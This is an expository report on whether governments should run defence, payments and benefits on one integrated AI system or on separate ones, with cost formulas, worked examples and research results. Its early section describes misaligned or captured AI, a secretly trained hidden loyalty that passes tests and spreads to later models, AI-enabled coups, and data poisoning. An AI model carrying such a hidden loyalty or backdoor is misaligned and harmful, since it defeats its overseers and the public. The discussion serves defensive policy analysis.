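# Economies of scope and competitive pressure toward general AI systems

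## What it means to keep AI systems separate by function

A government that wants AI for defence planning, payments and benefits offices can run all three on one AI system or keep three systems, none of which can act in another's field. Large companies face the same choice over their sales, accounts and personnel work. Each of these broad areas of work is a function. An integrated system serves several functions and can use the information and tools of all of them. A separation is any arrangement that stops one AI system from serving several functions or acting across them.

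Suppose a defence planner wants to move a brigade. An integrated system can draw up the plan, check that the money is there, pay the hauliers and look up which reservists are on sickness benefit. With three separate systems, the defence system only draws up the plan. An official, or a narrow channel that carries only payment requests, passes the bill to the payments system, and nobody in defence sees the benefits records. Separation is slower and may well cost more. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the government gains from it and how large the extra cost is. Economists have had a measure of that cost since the 1970s.

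### Why anyone would want three systems

An AI system can be faulty, misaligned (meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend), or captured by someone with no right to it. Any of these problems affects every function an integrated system serves, whereas separation limits it to one function and leaves the others working. A fault that affects several functions at once because they share a component is called a common failure. It does more harm than the number of functions suggests, because a state normally relies on its other functions to repair a broken one. For example, it needs working payments to hire people to fix benefits.

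In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) discuss the 2023 breach of Microsoft's online Exchange service by foreign attackers. The attackers were after particular US institutions, but the paper argues that the breach may have endangered every customer, including those who used only a few of Microsoft's cloud services, because the services are so closely connected. The case is an analogy, since the shared component was a cloud rather than an AI model, but the same mechanism applies to AI.

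The other reason to separate AI systems is to make it harder for a small group to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how such a group could use AI to take over a state, points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that replace these people and obey one leader remove that check. Someone inside an AI developer could also train a secret loyalty into a model, which would then behave well in tests and pass the loyalty on to later models it helped to build. If a government used one provider for all its AI, any hidden loyalty or security hole in the provider's models would be present in every system the government ran, including military ones.

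Forethought, however, proposes a different division from the one in the example, splitting military AI between suppliers and within the armed forces. It wants governments to buy military AI from several providers, and it wants a rule that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. If one developer supplied separate systems for three functions, all three could share the same secret loyalty. A captured defence system might also be enough on its own, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces could not intervene. Separation by function would still deny a plotter control of the rest of government, including the payroll, records and offices that a new ruler needs immediately. Forethought treats loyal AI in civil government as a danger even where no military AI exists, because it makes surveillance and the targeting of opponents much easier. Separation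 by function therefore makes a takeover harder without ruling it out, and it works better when the systems also come from different providers.

Separation may also have drawbacks. Forethought grants that centralising AI development could ease the race between developers, leave more room for spending on safety and protect models better against theft. A government that runs three systems must secure and audit all three, and may do so less well. The coup argument also depends on AI outperforming the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. The argument from ordinary faults does not, so a reader can accept it while doubting the coup argument.

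### General and specialised models

A general model is a single AI model that can do many unrelated kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, checking a ledger and writing a computer program. A specialised model is trained or tuned for a single domain or a narrow set of tasks, such as spotting fraudulent claims. The distinction is hard to apply because it requires deciding what to count.

The number of tasks a system performs depends on how finely they are divided. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its work could be described as social media, translation, or just predicting the next piece of text. The model does exactly one thing if that thing is predicting text. If it is doing social media, it looks very general, but so does ordinary encryption software, which is used in far more places.

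The European Union's AI Act comes closer to counting uses, because it ties generality to the variety of purposes a system can serve. This has the same ambiguity, since somebody has to decide where one purpose ends. A leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft in effect weighted uses by money, so that a system would count as generally intelligent once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that, by this standard, Aladdin, the investment software of the asset manager BlackRock, is much more general than any language model.

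They lean towards measuring generality by counting tools, meaning the separate requests that a system accepts from outside users. By this measure, a system is general if outside users can ask it for many things and specialised if they can ask for only a few well-specified ones, however complex it is internally. This is the most practical of the measures for planning a separation, because an auditor can read and shorten the list of accepted requests, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a general model can do.

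A general model can sit inside a narrow system. A benefits office might run a general model behind a screen that accepts only requests to check a claim. The model could plan a military campaign, but staff using the screen would have no way to ask it to. A government could therefore separate its functions without specialised models, by using three copies of the same general model. Whether that is enough separation depends on what the government is worried about.

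### Four levels of separation

A government can separate AI systems by function at four points, which the table lists from the lightest intervention to the heaviest. A base model, in the third row, is the broadly trained model from which a developer makes tuned versions.

| Level | What stays apart | In the example | What the functions still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Permissions and data | One system serves all three offices, but a session that a benefits officer opens cannot read defence files or release a payment | The running system and the model |
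| Deployment | The running copies, which have no common memory | Each office runs its own copy of the same model | The model |
| Tuning | The tuned versions of one base model | A developer tunes one version for military planning, one for payments and one for benefits law | The base model, with any fault already in it |
| Training | The models themselves | Three developers build three models independently | Perhaps chips, cloud services or training data |

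Each step down the table removes a shared component, and so removes one way the systems could fail together. Each step also tends to cost more. Access rules take administration and officials' time, while separate training means paying several times for work that an integrated system needs only once. The cost of separation therefore can't be estimated without specifying the level. It is easy to make a proposal look better than it is by claiming the protection of independently trained models while counting only the cost of a few access rules.

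### Economies of scope

Economies of scope are the savings from producing several things together instead of separately. John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out the theory of firms that make several products in *Economies of scale in multi-output production* (1977), and set out the idea under its present name in *Economies of scope* (1981).

The saving comes from inputs that several products can share. Saal, Arocena and colleagues (2012), in *Scale and scope economies and the efficient vertical and horizontal configuration*, a survey of research on water companies, follow Panzar and Willig in describing two kinds. One is an indivisible asset, which a firm must buy whole and would leave partly idle if it made only one product. The other is an input, such as know-how, that costs nothing to reuse for another product. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, add examples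 such as a management team that oversees several production lines, or brand advertising that raises sales of all the brand's products.

Willig gave the measure its usual form in 1979. For two products A and B, with C standing for the lowest cost of producing whatever is in the brackets, the degree of scope economies is

S = [C(A alone) + C(B alone) − C(A and B together)] / C(A and B together)

S is the extra cost of producing separately, as a share of the cost of producing together. Above zero, joint production is cheaper. Below zero, separation is cheaper, and economists speak of diseconomies of scope. (The dividing line appears as 1 in Pollitt and Steer (2011), in *Economies of Scale and Scope in Network Industries*, evidently by a slip, since the formula puts it at 0.)

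Suppose a hypothetical town needs gas and water. A company that supplies only gas would spend 70 million a year, and a company that supplies only water would spend 52 million. One company doing both would spend 100 million, because it digs up each street once and sends each household one bill. Then S = (70 + 52 − 100) / 100 = 0.22, so separate supply costs 22% more. If the combined company were so unwieldy that it spent 130 million, S would be (122 − 130) / 130, or about −0.06, and the town should keep the two apart. In the first case, the 22 million difference can correctly be described by two percentages, depending on the base. Separation adds 22% to the joint company's spending of 100 million, while joining two existing companies would save only 18% of the 122 million they now spend.

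The invented 0.22 is within the range that researchers have found. According to Saal and colleagues, studies of Italian utilities put the degree of scope economies for gas and water at 14% to 30%. Small Swiss companies that supplied gas, water and electricity saved 20% to 30% of total costs, while medium-sized ones saved only 4% to 15%. The evidence for water and sewerage is mixed, with some studies finding savings, some finding losses and some finding no clear result. In one British study, joint supply looked more expensive when the researchers ignored the quality of the service and cheaper when they allowed for it. Comparing costs makes sense only for work of the same standard, which will matter a good deal for AI.

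A large shared input need not mean a large loss from separation, either. Koh and Raval used data that the US Federal Trade Commission collected from big manufacturers between 1974 and 1977. About two-thirds of the firms reported shared capital and shared management spending, and in the average business line with shared inputs, the shared management spending was 3.7 times the line's own. Yet in their model, halving the shared inputs lowers a firm's revenue by only 3.4% on average. The loss is 2.3% for firms with two or three lines of business and 4.0% for firms with ten or more. The effect is small because a business line can largely replace shared inputs with its own. These percentages from 1970s manufacturing do not transfer to AI, but the loss from separating AI systems should also depend on how easily each function could replace what it now shares.

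Sharing an input does not always require a single producer. The economist David Teece made this objection in 1980 with an example that Pollitt and Steer retell. Fruit trees need space between them, and sheep can graze there, so a farmer who keeps both uses the land better than two specialists on separate plots. But the orchard owner can also rent the grass to a shepherd. The land is then fully used, each sticks to one trade, and the only extra cost is making and keeping the contract. Sometimes that cost is prohibitive. Pollitt and Steer contrast the orchard with a furnace that can smelt metal for both nuts and bolts. Two firms sharing it would face so much awkward bargaining over its use that it would be better for one firm to make both. A government that separates its AI might similarly keep part of the saving by renting one data centre for three systems, but the systems would then still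 share that component.

Panzar and Willig concluded that economies of scope are precisely the condition under which firms with several products emerge in a competitive market, provided that the cost figures include the cost of running the organisation as well as the cost of production. A positive S then means that separation raises an organisation's costs and gives its competitors a reason to integrate, which affects whether the separation can last.

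### Scope, scale and the single cheapest producer

Economies of scale, the savings from making more of the same thing, are easy to confuse with economies of scope, because dividing a firm by product also leaves each part smaller than the original firm. If costs then rise, the cause may be the loss of size rather than the loss of variety. The distinction also depends partly on how output is classified. Pollitt and Steer imagine a vehicle factory of the most efficient size. All its savings come from scale if its owners describe the output as vehicles, but some of the same savings come from scope if they describe it as cars and vans.

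Scale and scope can also point in opposite directions. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, uses a cost function in which q1 and q2 are the quantities of two products:

C = q1 + q2 + (q1 × q2)^(1/3)

To produce eight units of each output, two specialists spend 8 apiece, or 16 in total. A joint producer spends 8 + 8 plus the cube root of 64, which is 4, for a total of 20. S is (16 − 20) / 20 = −0.2, so separation is cheaper. If the joint producer doubles both outputs, its cost rises from 20 to about 38.3, which is less than double, so it has economies of scale. Its unit costs would fall as it grew, making it look more and more efficient, even though two specialists could have done the same work for less throughout.

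S compares only two arrangements: everything together, or one producer for each product. To say that one producer is cheapest for everything is a stronger statement. Its cost must be lower than the total under every possible division of the work, including a division between two producers who each make half of both products:

C(all the output) < C(first part) + C(second part) + … , however one divides the output

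Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive, and they call an industry with such a cost function a natural monopoly. William Baumol formulated the definition this way in 1977, according to the economist Eli Noam.

For a single product, one producer can supply the market most cheaply if average cost keeps falling over the whole range of output the market needs, but this condition is not strictly necessary. Joskow gives the example C = 1 + q², where C is total cost and q is output. Average cost is lowest at one unit and rises after that, but a single producer remains cheapest up to about 1.41 units because a second producer would have to pay the fixed cost of 1 again. At two units, one producer would spend 5, while two producers making one unit each would spend a total of 4. The cheapest arrangement therefore depends on demand as well as technology, and a small market may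 support one producer where a large one has room for several.

With several products, economies of scope are necessary for subadditivity but not sufficient. They are sufficient if the average extra cost of adding each product to the others also falls as that product's quantity rises. For the government in the example, a positive S would show that one system for defence planning, payments and benefits costs less than three, but not that the state should own exactly one. Two integrated systems from rival providers, each handling all three functions for half the country, might cost less still, and would at least divide the supply as Forethought recommends.

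### The questions to answer, in order

When European governments began splitting up utilities, *Economies of Scale and Scope in Multi-Utilities* (Farsi, Fetz and Filippini, 2008) argued that any efficiency gained from the split had to be weighed against the economies of scope lost. The gain from separating AI systems is mostly in safety, which is harder to value in money, but it must be weighed against the same kind of loss. The first four questions below address what is lost by separating systems. The questions about rivals follow because the pressure to abandon a separation depends heavily on how much there is to gain by abandoning it.

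1. What does the separation cost in money and computing, at the level that the decision-maker has in mind?
2. Does a general model do each job better than the specialised model that would take its place?
3. Can the work be divided between systems at all, or do too many tasks need the information and tools of several functions at once?
4. What would the separation cost in a crisis, when hours may matter more than money?
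5. Would firms in competition with one another keep to it? The doubt is greatest for a voluntary separation, one that the parties can end without breaking a law or an enforceable agreement.
6. Would rival states keep to it, when no authority above them can make them?
7. How should one design the separation so that it lasts, and how would anyone notice that it had begun to fail?

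## Working out what separation costs in money and computing

A government that runs defence planning, payments and benefits on AI pays for training, adaptation, serving, security and testing. Using three systems instead of one multiplies some of these costs and barely changes others, so estimating S starts with sorting the costs into these two groups.

### Which costs separation multiplies

Developers train a base model on a very large body of text and other data. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of the market for large AI models, treats training as a fixed cost, because the developer pays it before the first user arrives and pays no more as others join. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Gemini Ultra, a Google model of 2023. Such spending was roughly tripling every year. Had that trend held, the computing for a leading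 model of 2025 would have cost about $1.2 billion. These estimates usually leave out the trial runs that precede the final one. Developers also replace their models often, and they pay for training again with each generation.

Adapting the base model to one kind of work takes staff, labelled examples and some further training. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a second, much smaller fixed cost for each area of application. The organisation usually has the relevant records already. Separation hardly changes this cost, because a model has to be trained on benefits law before it can decide claims, whether or not the same system also plans troop movements.

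Serving a model means running it to answer users' requests, and the cost grows with use. In September 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, roughly syllables) that its GPT-4o model wrote. Three systems that divide the same requests do about as much computing as one if all the models are the same size, though they may need more spare machines.

Security costs depend partly on the model and partly on where it runs. Running three copies of one model means guarding three installations, because a thief could steal the model from any of them. If three models are trained independently, each development project also needs its own protection.

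An integrated system saves only on the general tests of the model, because each office must still test its own work. Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that general testing cannot show that an AI application works for a particular organisation, because the model's supplier does not know that organisation's aims, data or surroundings. Both are affiliated with Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and would gain from more testing, but their argument does not depend on that. The benefits office must test benefits work, and test it again after each update to the model, whatever the other offices do. It must test whole tasks as well as individual steps, because a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a four-step task correctly only 66% of the time. An integrated system also needs tests that separate systems largely avoid, such as checking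 that a benefits officer's session cannot open defence files.

| Cost | Integrated system | Three copies, or three tuned versions, of one model | Three independently trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Once | Once | Three times |
| Adaptation | For each function | For each function | For each function |
| Serving | By use | By use, perhaps with more idle capacity | By use, perhaps with more idle capacity |
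| Security | One model, one installation | One model, three installations | Three models, three installations |
| Testing | Model once, each function's work, and the barriers between functions | Model once (each version if tuned), and each function's work | Each model, and each function's work |

### A worked example for three functions

The figures in this example are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and cover the working life of one generation of models. Training a general model costs 600, adapting it costs 20 per function, and serving it costs 100 per function. A specialised model is smaller, so it costs 150 to train and 40 to serve, though adapting it also costs 20. Each separate copy of the general model costs another 15 to guard, monitor and update.

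| Arrangement | Training | Adaptation | Serving | Operations | Total | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated system | 600 | 60 | 300 | – | 960 | – |
| Three copies of the same general model | 600 | 60 | 300 | 45 | 1,005 | 0.05 |
| Three independently trained general models | 1,800 | 60 | 300 | left out | 2,160 | 1.25 |
| Three specialised models | 450 | 60 | 120 | left out | 630 | −0.34 |

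Adding the same 45 for operations to the last two rows would bring them to 2,205 and 675, and S to 1.30 and −0.30, but would not change the conclusions.

The cost of separation depends mostly on the level at which systems are separated. Separate copies cost 5% more than an integrated system, and independently trained general models cost 125% more. Separation at the tuning level costs about as much as separate copies, because the integrated system also has to be adapted to each function. Access rules alone should cost less than either. A government's objection to separation on grounds of cost therefore applies mostly to independent training.

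The −0.34 in the last row assumes that the specialised models do the job equally well. They save 330, but if their extra mistakes cost the government more than that in wrong payments and officials' time, they are more expensive overall. Even if the quality is equal, the saving disappears if each specialised model costs 260 to train instead of 150.

Heavier use also lowers S. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that AI's main energy burden has moved from one-off training to serving, partly because newer models do far more computing per question. If serving in the example cost five times as much, the integrated system would cost 2,160 and three independent general models would cost 3,360. The difference is still 1,200, but S falls from 1.25 to 0.56. Heavy use also increases the relative advantage of the smaller, specialised models, whose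 S falls from −0.34 to −0.49.

The example leaves out the work of passing requests between systems. The OECD cites an industry estimate that a customer-service contact costs $3 to $6 when a person handles it and $0.25 to $0.50 when an AI agent does. If separation meant officials had to handle five million requests at $5 each, it would add $25 million, more than half the operations cost of three copies. An automatic channel that carries only payment requests would avoid most of this cost.

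### When a vendor has already paid for the training

Few governments would train a general model themselves. As the OECD points out, an organisation can rent access to someone else's model, or download an open one, and adapt it without paying to train its own. A vendor that sells worldwide spreads the training cost over all its customers.

Suppose the government's share of a general model's training is 5%, or 30 million, and the other costs are as before.

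| Arrangement | Total | S |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated system from one vendor | 390 | – |
| Three copies of that vendor's model | 435 | 0.12 |
| Three general models from three vendors | 450 | 0.15 |
| Three specialised models built for this government alone | 630 | 0.62 |
| Three specialised models sold worldwide, with the same 5% share | 202.5 | −0.48 |

The last three rows again leave out operations. With operations included, the three vendors would cost 495, giving an S of 0.27, still far below 1.25. Independence between models has become affordable because other customers pay for most of it. It may be cheaper still if vendors recover their training costs through a charge for each use, because the government would then give each vendor a third of its business and pay each a third of the charge. The only extra cost would be the 45 for operations, the same as for three copies of one model.

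Specialised models were the cheapest option when the government paid for all the training, but they are now the most expensive if nobody else buys them. A benefits fraud detector could find customers in many countries, but a planning model built around one army's doctrine and equipment probably could not. The cost case for specialised models may therefore be weakest in military planning, where a government most wants separation.

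A vendor's price can also differ from its cost. Korinek and Vipra wrote that many observers in 2024 thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. They worry that the market could follow earlier digital platforms, where a few survivors charged monopoly prices after years of losses. A government that bases its estimate on today's prices should check what happens to S if those prices double, and whether it could change supplier.

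### Mistaking scale for scope

Three independently trained general models cost 1,200 million more than an integrated system when the government bears all the training. The extra cost comes from training the models separately rather than from dividing the work by function, as a division by region shows. If the government built three integrated systems, one for each third of the country, and trained each independently, training would cost 1,800 million, as before, and serving 300 million. Adaptation would rise to 180 million because each system would have to learn all three functions. The total would be 2,280 million, which is 120 million more than for the division by function.

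The extra 1,200 therefore comes from training three models instead of one, and would arise however the government divided the work between them. In the previous section's terms, most of the loss is a loss of economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra attribute economies of scale in AI to high fixed costs and low running costs, and economies of scope to one model's ability to serve many industries. Both savings come from spreading the same training cost. They expect the economies of scope to be "very large", but they infer this from the cost structure and do not measure them.

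A loss of scale shrinks as use grows or as more customers share the cost, so a function large enough to keep a model busy loses little by having its own. A loss of scope lasts as long as the functions have something to share that each would otherwise have to duplicate. An assessor can tell the two losses apart by comparing the proposed separation with another arrangement that has the same number of models of the same size, as the regional example does.

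### What pooled computing capacity saves

Serving also requires enough machines for busy days. Suppose each of the three functions needs 100 units of computing on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand typically differs from its average) of 30, and the three demands vary independently. If the planner provides for the average plus two standard deviations, each function on its own needs 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 units, or 480 for all three.

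A shared pool has to cover an average of 300. Busy days in one function often fall on quiet days in another, so the standard deviation of the total is less than 90:

√(30² + 30² + 30²) ≈ 52

The pool needs 300 + 2 × 52 = 404 units. Separate capacity is 19% larger but less reliable. If demand is normally distributed, the pool runs short about 2% of the time, while at least one of the three separate functions runs short nearly 7% of the time.

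These figures assume that the demands are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the pool needs 447 units. If all the demands peak together, the standard deviations add up to 90, the pool needs 480 units, and pooling saves nothing. A war or a banking collapse could make demand for defence, payments and benefits peak at the same time, so a planner who estimates the correlation from ordinary months will overstate what pooling saves in the worst months.

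If half of the 300 million for serving in the worked example pays for capacity, holding that capacity separately for each system would cost about 28 million more, raising S for three copies from 0.05 to 0.08. Renting machines in one data centre for all three systems would avoid this extra cost, but someone would have to decide whose work goes first when capacity runs out.

### What is gained by training on everything together

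Combining functions in one model spreads the cost, and training data for one function might also improve performance on the others. Text on contract law, for example, may help a model with both army procurement and benefits appeals. If so, three separate models would each need more training to reach the same standard, which would be a true loss of economies of scope.

Researchers at Apple tested a related question. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, sorted web text into 16 clusters by subject. They trained one model on all of it for a time, copied the model 16 times, and trained each copy further on a single cluster. With D tokens of shared training, K domains and D′ tokens for each domain, the total amount of training is

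D + K × D′

A token of shared training can help all K domains, while a token of specialised training helps only one. Splitting therefore becomes worthwhile once a specialised token improves its own domain more than K times as much as a shared token does. Larger models reach that point later.

The experiments used models with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and kept the total amount of training fixed. Copies with no shared training did much worse than a single model trained on everything. Copies split after about 40 billion tokens of shared training roughly matched the single model, and copies split at the best point beat it by 1.5% to 2% on question-answering tests. The results favour separation at the tuning level, after shared training, over independent training from scratch on narrow data, although the models were tiny by current standards.

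How much sharing helps depends on how far the domains overlap. In a smaller experiment, Seto and colleagues had a model memorise two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each. When the two books were identical, more joint training was always better. When the books shared half their entries or none, and computing was limited, the model did best with 20% to 40% of the training done jointly. With much more joint training, it could not hold both books and its accuracy collapsed. Real functions share language, arithmetic and law, so they overlap more than two unrelated phone books, though their detailed rules and records probably overlap much less.

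Data also differs from other shared inputs because copying it costs almost nothing. Three developers can train on the same public text, and apart from licence fees, the main expense they duplicate is computing. Separation does keep each developer from using the other functions' private records, but that loss may be modest, since extra data helps less and less. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm with less data can catch up if the returns to data fall fast enough. Seto and colleagues suggest using only shareable data in the joint training phase and keeping private data for the separate phase. In the government's case, the defence version could then learn from defence files that the other two never see, at little extra cost.

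The Apple results relied on a program that sent each question to whichever of the 16 models suited it best, which would not be possible if functions were separated. When the researchers allowed only two models for each task, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. A benefits system that is not allowed to use the payments model would face this kind of loss on questions that involve both benefits and payments.

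### When a small specialised model pays for itself

A specialised model costs money up front and saves some each time it runs. If F is the extra cost of creating it, g the cost of serving one token with the general model and s the cost with the specialised one, it breaks even after

F / (g − s) tokens

In the worked example, suppose a general model is free to download and costs 100 million to serve for one function. Building a specialised model would cost 150 million and lower the serving cost to 40 million. The saving of 60 million is less than the cost of building the specialised model, which would break even only if the function were used 2.5 times as much.

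Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, estimated a break-even point for real models. They work with DatologyAI, which prepares training data and so has an interest in the result. Organisations usually specialise a model by tuning a finished general one on their own data. Baek and colleagues instead mixed that data into the original training, where it made up 1% to 5% of the text and was repeated many times, and then tuned the model as usual. A one-billion-parameter model specialised this way costs more to create than a tuned version of an existing three-billion-parameter model, but it is a third of the size and cheaper to run. They estimated that the savings would cover the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use.

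Suppose a benefits agency handles ten million claims a year and the model processes 20,000 tokens for each. At 200 billion tokens a year, the agency would take five years to reach the break-even point of a trillion tokens, and by then a better model would almost certainly have replaced this one. A payments system that checks every transaction in a country could break even much sooner.

The saving is also real only where the small model is good enough, and that varied widely between subjects. The researchers measured how much of the quality gap between ordinary small and large models the small specialised model closed. It closed 23% of the gap in chemistry, 81% in written music and 133% in mathematical proofs, where it overtook the larger model. Early specialisation helped most where general web text had taught the model least. In a separate test on translation from English into Japanese,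 the benefit rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers cut the Japanese in the general training text. By this logic, specialised training is more promising for military signals or payment codes than for letters to claimants. It also requires enough data, because with only 3 million to 30 million tokens of specialist text, mixing it in from the start could make the final model worse.

These models were specialised in a limited sense, because at least 95% of their training text was still general. They also kept more of their general knowledge than models tuned in the usual way. A government that buys a specialised model for its low running cost should not assume the model can do nothing else.

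Work on computer vision shows a similar trade-off. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) trained vision models to work in particular buildings, for uses such as household robots. Each new site needs its own training, so the total training cost grows with the number of sites. But a small specialised model could outperform general ones that take four times as much computing to run, and after enough use the saving covers the training. The specialised models fell behind a leading general model when they learned only from the building's sensors, and overtook it once they also learned from the outputs of existing general models. Their low price therefore depends on someone else having paid to train those general models, whose weaknesses they may inherit.

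### Cheap models and unequal quality

An integrated system does not have to use a large model for everything. A router is a program that sends each question to one of several models, ideally the cheapest that can answer it. In *Models Under Scope*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a router that predicts whether each model would answer correctly and how many tokens it would use. A setting controls how the router weighs accuracy against cost.

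| Choice of model | Correct answers | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model every time | 65.1% | $2.50 |
| Router set for low cost | 53.6% | $0.03 |
| Router at a middle setting | 66.3% | $0.22 |
| Router set for accuracy | 75.0% | $0.63 |

According to the paper's summary, routing can raise accuracy by up to 25.7% or cut costs by up to 95.1%, but these results come from different settings. The low-cost setting loses a good part of the accuracy. The fair comparison is the middle setting, which performed slightly better than the most expensive model and cost 91% less, so its saving did not come from lower quality.

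Routing makes the worked example less favourable to specialised models. The S of −0.34 compares specialised models with an integrated system that uses its most expensive model for every request. An integrated system with a router could also send simple claims to a small model, which would remove much of the specialised models' advantage. Belova and colleagues propose replacing large general models with many small expert models and a program that divides questions between them. They expect enormous energy savings, but this is a design for the future and they have not measured its total cost. If one program passed work between legal, medical and financial expert models, they would again form an integrated system. A government can keep both the savings and the separation by giving each function its own router.

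General models also differ widely in price. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open model that anyone can download, subject to its licence. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on a coding test drawn from Amazon's own businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes Ergo as promising faster and cheaper coding, with tradeoffs in performance and licensing. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives Ergo's price on Amazon's cloud service as $1 and $3, which by the usual convention means per million tokens read and written. GPT-4o's 2024 price works out at $10 per million tokens written.

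Ergo is cheap, but it has 1.1 trillion parameters according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), about a thousand times as many as the specialised models in the break-even study, so it is poor evidence that narrow models save money. It does show that a government could give each function its own copy of a capable general model without paying for any training. Companies appear to be moving towards such models, according to *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs* (Nolan, 2026), but the claim comes from Amazon's chief technology officer, whose company has an interest in making it.

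Whether the cheaper model is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt costs 1 with Ergo and 10 with Opus. Counting only successful attempts, Ergo would then cost about 1.5 for each task it completes and Opus about 11.7. But Ergo fails on about 35% of tasks and Opus on about 15%. If each failure does damage worth X, the average cost of a task is

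Ergo: 1 + 0.35X

Opus: 10 + 0.15X

The two systems cost the same when X is 45. Ergo is cheaper below that value, despite its lower score, and Opus is cheaper above it. X is well below 45 for a draft letter that an official will read anyway, but it could be far above 45 for a wrongly released payment. Failure rates also vary with the task. Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus on one public coding test, 74% against 71%, but much lower on a set of scientific computing tasks, 21% against 61%. A government therefore needs failure rates from its own tasks to know which system is cheaper.

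## Testing whether a general model does each job better

A cheaper specialised model saves money only if it does the work as well as a general one. Two bodies of theory are relevant, and they seem at first to conflict. One implies that learning several things together reduces the total error, even when they are unrelated. The other implies that a model built for one job can always do that job at least as well as a model built for many.

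### Stein's paradox

In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein discovered the effect behind the case for generality. Suppose three offices each want to know how many days their average case takes. Each measures a sample of its own cases, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one day. A plan made beforehand assumed 20 days for every office. The offices measure 23, 21 and 19 days.

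The specialised approach takes each office's own measurement as its estimate. The general approach uses all three measurements to decide how far to move each one towards the plan:

estimate = 20 + (1 − 1/Q) × (measurement − 20)

Q is the sum of the squared distances from the plan, here 3² + 1² + 1² = 11. Each distance therefore shrinks by one-eleventh, and the estimates become 22.7, 20.9 and 19.1 days. The numerator in 1/Q is the number of offices minus two, so the method needs at least three offices.

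The table gives the average total of the three squared errors if the offices repeated the exercise many times. The figures are illustrative.

| True distances from the plan, in days | Separate estimates | Combined estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.59 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 2.87 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 3 | just under 3 |

The combined estimates have the lower total error in every row, and would for any other true values. This is paradoxical because one office's cases contain no information about another's. The gain is small unless the plan was roughly right.

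The guarantee also covers only the total. In the third row, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1.22 for the office that is really three days off the plan, while it falls to about 0.82 for each of the other two. Similarly, a general system could be better overall but worse at defence planning.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues find the statistical argument compelling. They suggest that it may partly explain why AI models have improved so much by training on varied data, and they point to recommendation systems, which predict one user's tastes much better by learning from similar users. But they object that the paradox ignores the computing needed to learn from the data, which may be far greater for a general model. They also object that the argument treats all the data as safe to learn from. Pooling records makes it easier to identify anonymous people, and someone who plants false data in one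 collection can distort what the model does everywhere. Recommendation systems have this weakness too, since fake accounts can influence what billions of people see.

The point about computing matters little to a government that rents a general model, because the vendor has already done the training. The point about unsafe data is stronger, at least if the government plans to train one model on both benefits records and defence files. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that more varied training data makes the malicious or sensitive parts harder to find and remove.

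### What the best specialist can do

*A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can take on any task in a field without further training. It proves that the best such model cannot beat the best single-task model at its task under the same constraints.

The proof compares the models available with and without the extra jobs. Suppose a hundred possible models are small enough for the benefits office's machines, and thirty of those can also plan troop movements and check payments acceptably. The office can choose from all hundred if it needs only a benefits model, but from just thirty if the model must also do the other two jobs. The best benefits model among the hundred is at least as good as the best among the thirty, since the hundred include the thirty. McDermott and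 colleagues conclude that when a general model does outperform a specialist, its advantage must come from something else, such as more efficient learning or greater capacity.

However, one general model can match every specialist under some conditions. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a condition that determines when this is possible, although the paper does not discuss specialists. A language model with fixed weights can reach the lowest possible error on its training tasks only if it represents differently all the situations that those tasks require it to distinguish.

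For example, suppose a benefits rule pays people who left the army before 1 April and refuses those who left later, and the two groups are equally large. A model that treats both groups alike can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%. By the usual measure of prediction error, its loss is one bit on each such question, whereas a model that uses the date can have zero loss. If one question in ten depends on the date, ignoring it adds an average of 0.1 bits per question. The payments office never needs this distinction. A general model with enough capacity for the distinctions all three offices need can match each specialist, but one without enough capacity must do worse on at least one office's questions.

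Dalla Riva also predicts that pressure towards simpler models will tend to remove first the distinctions that improve prediction least, so an obscure benefits rule is more at risk than a common one. Better prompts cannot restore a distinction that the model has not learned, though they can help it use one that it has. Dalla Riva checked the mathematics on very small language models trained on translations of three books, and offers the implications for large models as predictions.

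These results are compatible with Stein's paradox because McDermott and colleagues compare the best models that could exist, while the paradox concerns what can be learned from limited and noisy data. If each office in the example measured a hundred times as many cases, combining the estimates in the third row would reduce the total error by less than 0.1%, instead of about 4%. A general model therefore helps when a function has little data of its own and skills learned elsewhere transfer to it. A payments office with billions of past transactions may gain little from a model also trained on military history, but a planning staff with records of only a few wars may gain more from a general model if some of the model's other training data resembles its work.

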